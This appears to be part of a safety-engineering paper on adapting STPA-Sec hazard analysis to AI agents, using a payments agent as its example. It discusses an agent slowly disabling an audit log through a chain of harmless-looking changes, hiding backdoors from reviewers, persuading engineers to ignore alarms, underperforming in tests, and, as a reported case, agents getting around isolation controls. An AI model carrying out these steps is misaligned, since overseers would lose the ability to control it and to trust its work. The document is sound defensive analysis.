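- The developer releases an updated model before repeating the tests under heavy load.
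- The payments company sets a target for closed tickets while the agent has permission to change the code that the log depends on.

In each case, the analyst can name someone who can prevent the action. Leveson and Thomas already count development and maintenance among the ways to control safety. They also warn that a manufacturer may update an aircraft's software over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. A supplier could change the payments agent's objective in the same way, without the release engineer knowing.

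The inquiry may still fail, because developers do not fully understand how training produces a model's dispositions. If it does, the analyst should record the origin as unknown in the scenario, and the company should rely more on barriers outside the agent. The added question needs a follow-up to address the objection. An analyst who gives the agent's objective as a cause must also say what made that objective likely and who could change those conditions.

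### Capability without a limit

An analyst can imagine a sufficiently capable agent doing almost anything, including finding an unknown flaw in the deployment system, persuading the release engineer to ignore an alarm, or hiding a backdoor that no reviewer could recognise. If the analysis must cover every such scenario, it never ends, and the company cannot tell which constraints are worth building.

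Howard ran into this problem with human attackers. An earlier version of his method put most of the security analysis in the search for causes, which made that step very complicated. He also argues that the insider in his example would be hard to find by examining commands, because the meters could keep working normally while carrying malware. The analyst would have to consider hidden malware for every command in every system. Howard calls the set of possible adversaries and actions unbounded, so he considers only a few adversaries and the paths they would most likely take.

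His criticism of ordinary STPA stems partly from how he defines its purpose. He says the method considers security only where it affects safety, but Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, including a leak of sensitive information. If the analyst lists compromised meters as a hazard, a message carrying malware is an unsafe control action even when the meters still work. His point about the number of possible attacks is harder to answer.

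Leveson and Thomas call it hopeless to examine every possible flaw in a complex system. They advise analysts to start with the hazards and unsafe control actions and work backwards, which leaves far fewer causes to consider. If the payments agent has 30 unsafe control actions, the analyst has to ask about its objective 30 times, each time for a specific command and context, rather than list everything the agent might ever do.

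Each answer still depends on what the agent can reach and how skilled it is. Analysts can state their assumptions about both by adapting Howard's description of an adversary and adding a test for each assumption.

| Property | Assumption about the payments agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Its choices may favour closed tickets or speed, and it may have other objectives that nobody has identified | Vary whether disabling the log produces each outcome |
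| Access | It can deploy approved changes but cannot edit the audit-log check | Try to edit the check with the agent's credentials |
| Information | It can read the code and past incident reports but not the schedule of extra reviews | Search everything the agent can read for the schedule |
| Capability | Reviewers miss fewer than 10 per cent of the harmful changes it could hide | Have specialists use a copy of the agent to hide harmful changes, and count how many the reviewers catch |

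If the specialists hide 50 harmful changes and the reviewers catch them all, the company can be 95 per cent confident that reviewers miss fewer than about 6 per cent of such changes, which supports the assumption in the table. The result applies only to changes of a similar kind, hidden with similar skill. An agent that performed below its ability in the test, or a later version of the model, could hide changes better.

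Assumptions about an agent's access are usually more reliable than assumptions about its skill, because the company sets the permissions and can inspect them. But OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, so the analyst should also consider access the agent could plausibly obtain.

Howard accepts a sample of possible attacks if experts judge that it includes the most likely or most damaging ones. He suggests that three adversaries could be enough if one threatens confidentiality, one integrity and one availability. The payments company could consider an agent that leaks customer data, one that corrupts records and one that stops the service. This would make the limits of the analysis visible to a reviewer who disagreed with them, though it would not prove that the company had thought of everything.

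### Plans that span several commands

Even with stated limits, a capable agent could spread a harmful plan over several commands that each look harmless. For example, suppose that in March the payments agent adds an option to record only a sample of transfers, which is useful for testing. In April, it makes the service choose the sample size automatically according to load. In May, it changes the formula so that the sample falls to zero at the busiest times. The release engineer might reasonably approve each change, yet together they disable the log while payments are running.

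STPA can represent the last step because Leveson and Thomas let the context of an unsafe control action include previous actions. The analyst can write that the agent changes the formula after making the sample size automatic. But the analyst has to think of the sequence first, and going through commands one at a time is a poor way to find it.

Attack trees are better suited to plans of this kind, and Altawairqi and Maarek's complaint about STPA's neglect of intentional causes is most convincing here. In the trees they describe, an analyst can show which steps an attacker must combine, which are alternatives and, in some versions, the order in which they must happen. The analyst can also attach a defence to any step. For the payments company, a defence might be a test that measures how many transfers the log records under heavy load, regardless of which changes came before.

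The attack trees start from the attacker's aim, so they are hard to build when nobody knows the agent's objective. The analyst can instead put an STPA hazard at the top, such as the service processing payments without a working log, and work out how someone with the agent's access could cause it. The tree would then cover any objective that the missing log might help the agent achieve.

A tree also does not adapt to changed defences the way an agent might. A red-team exercise, in which people or another model look for a way past the defences, can test this directly. These methods should be used alongside STPA-Sec rather than within it, because they require a different kind of search and different skills.

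### Which changes the objections justify

Most of the objections lead to changes that would fit on a single page of guidance for analysts.

| Objection | Type of change | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| A controller exists to enforce constraints | Definition | Record a controller's assigned responsibilities separately from what its choices tend to bring about |
| Nobody specified the objective | Definition | A control algorithm may come from a specification, from training or from both |
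| An adversary must be a second party | Added question | Might the controller choose this command because it serves its objective, while correctly representing the danger? |
| A statistical model has no intent | Definition | A command serves an outcome if the controller chooses it more often when it produces that outcome, with other conditions the same |
| Blame ends the inquiry | Follow-up to the question | What in the training, targets or permissions made this choice likely, and who can change it? |
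| Capability has no limit | Separate method | State and test the assumed access and capability, then use attack trees or a red team to look for plans |

An analyst can use the changed definitions and the question with little effort for any learned controller that gives commands. The separate work takes more effort because it requires security specialists and has to be repeated when the model changes. It is hard to justify for an agent that can only suggest changes to documentation, but much easier to justify for the payments agent, which can make many changes over several months and read the code of the safeguards that should stop it.
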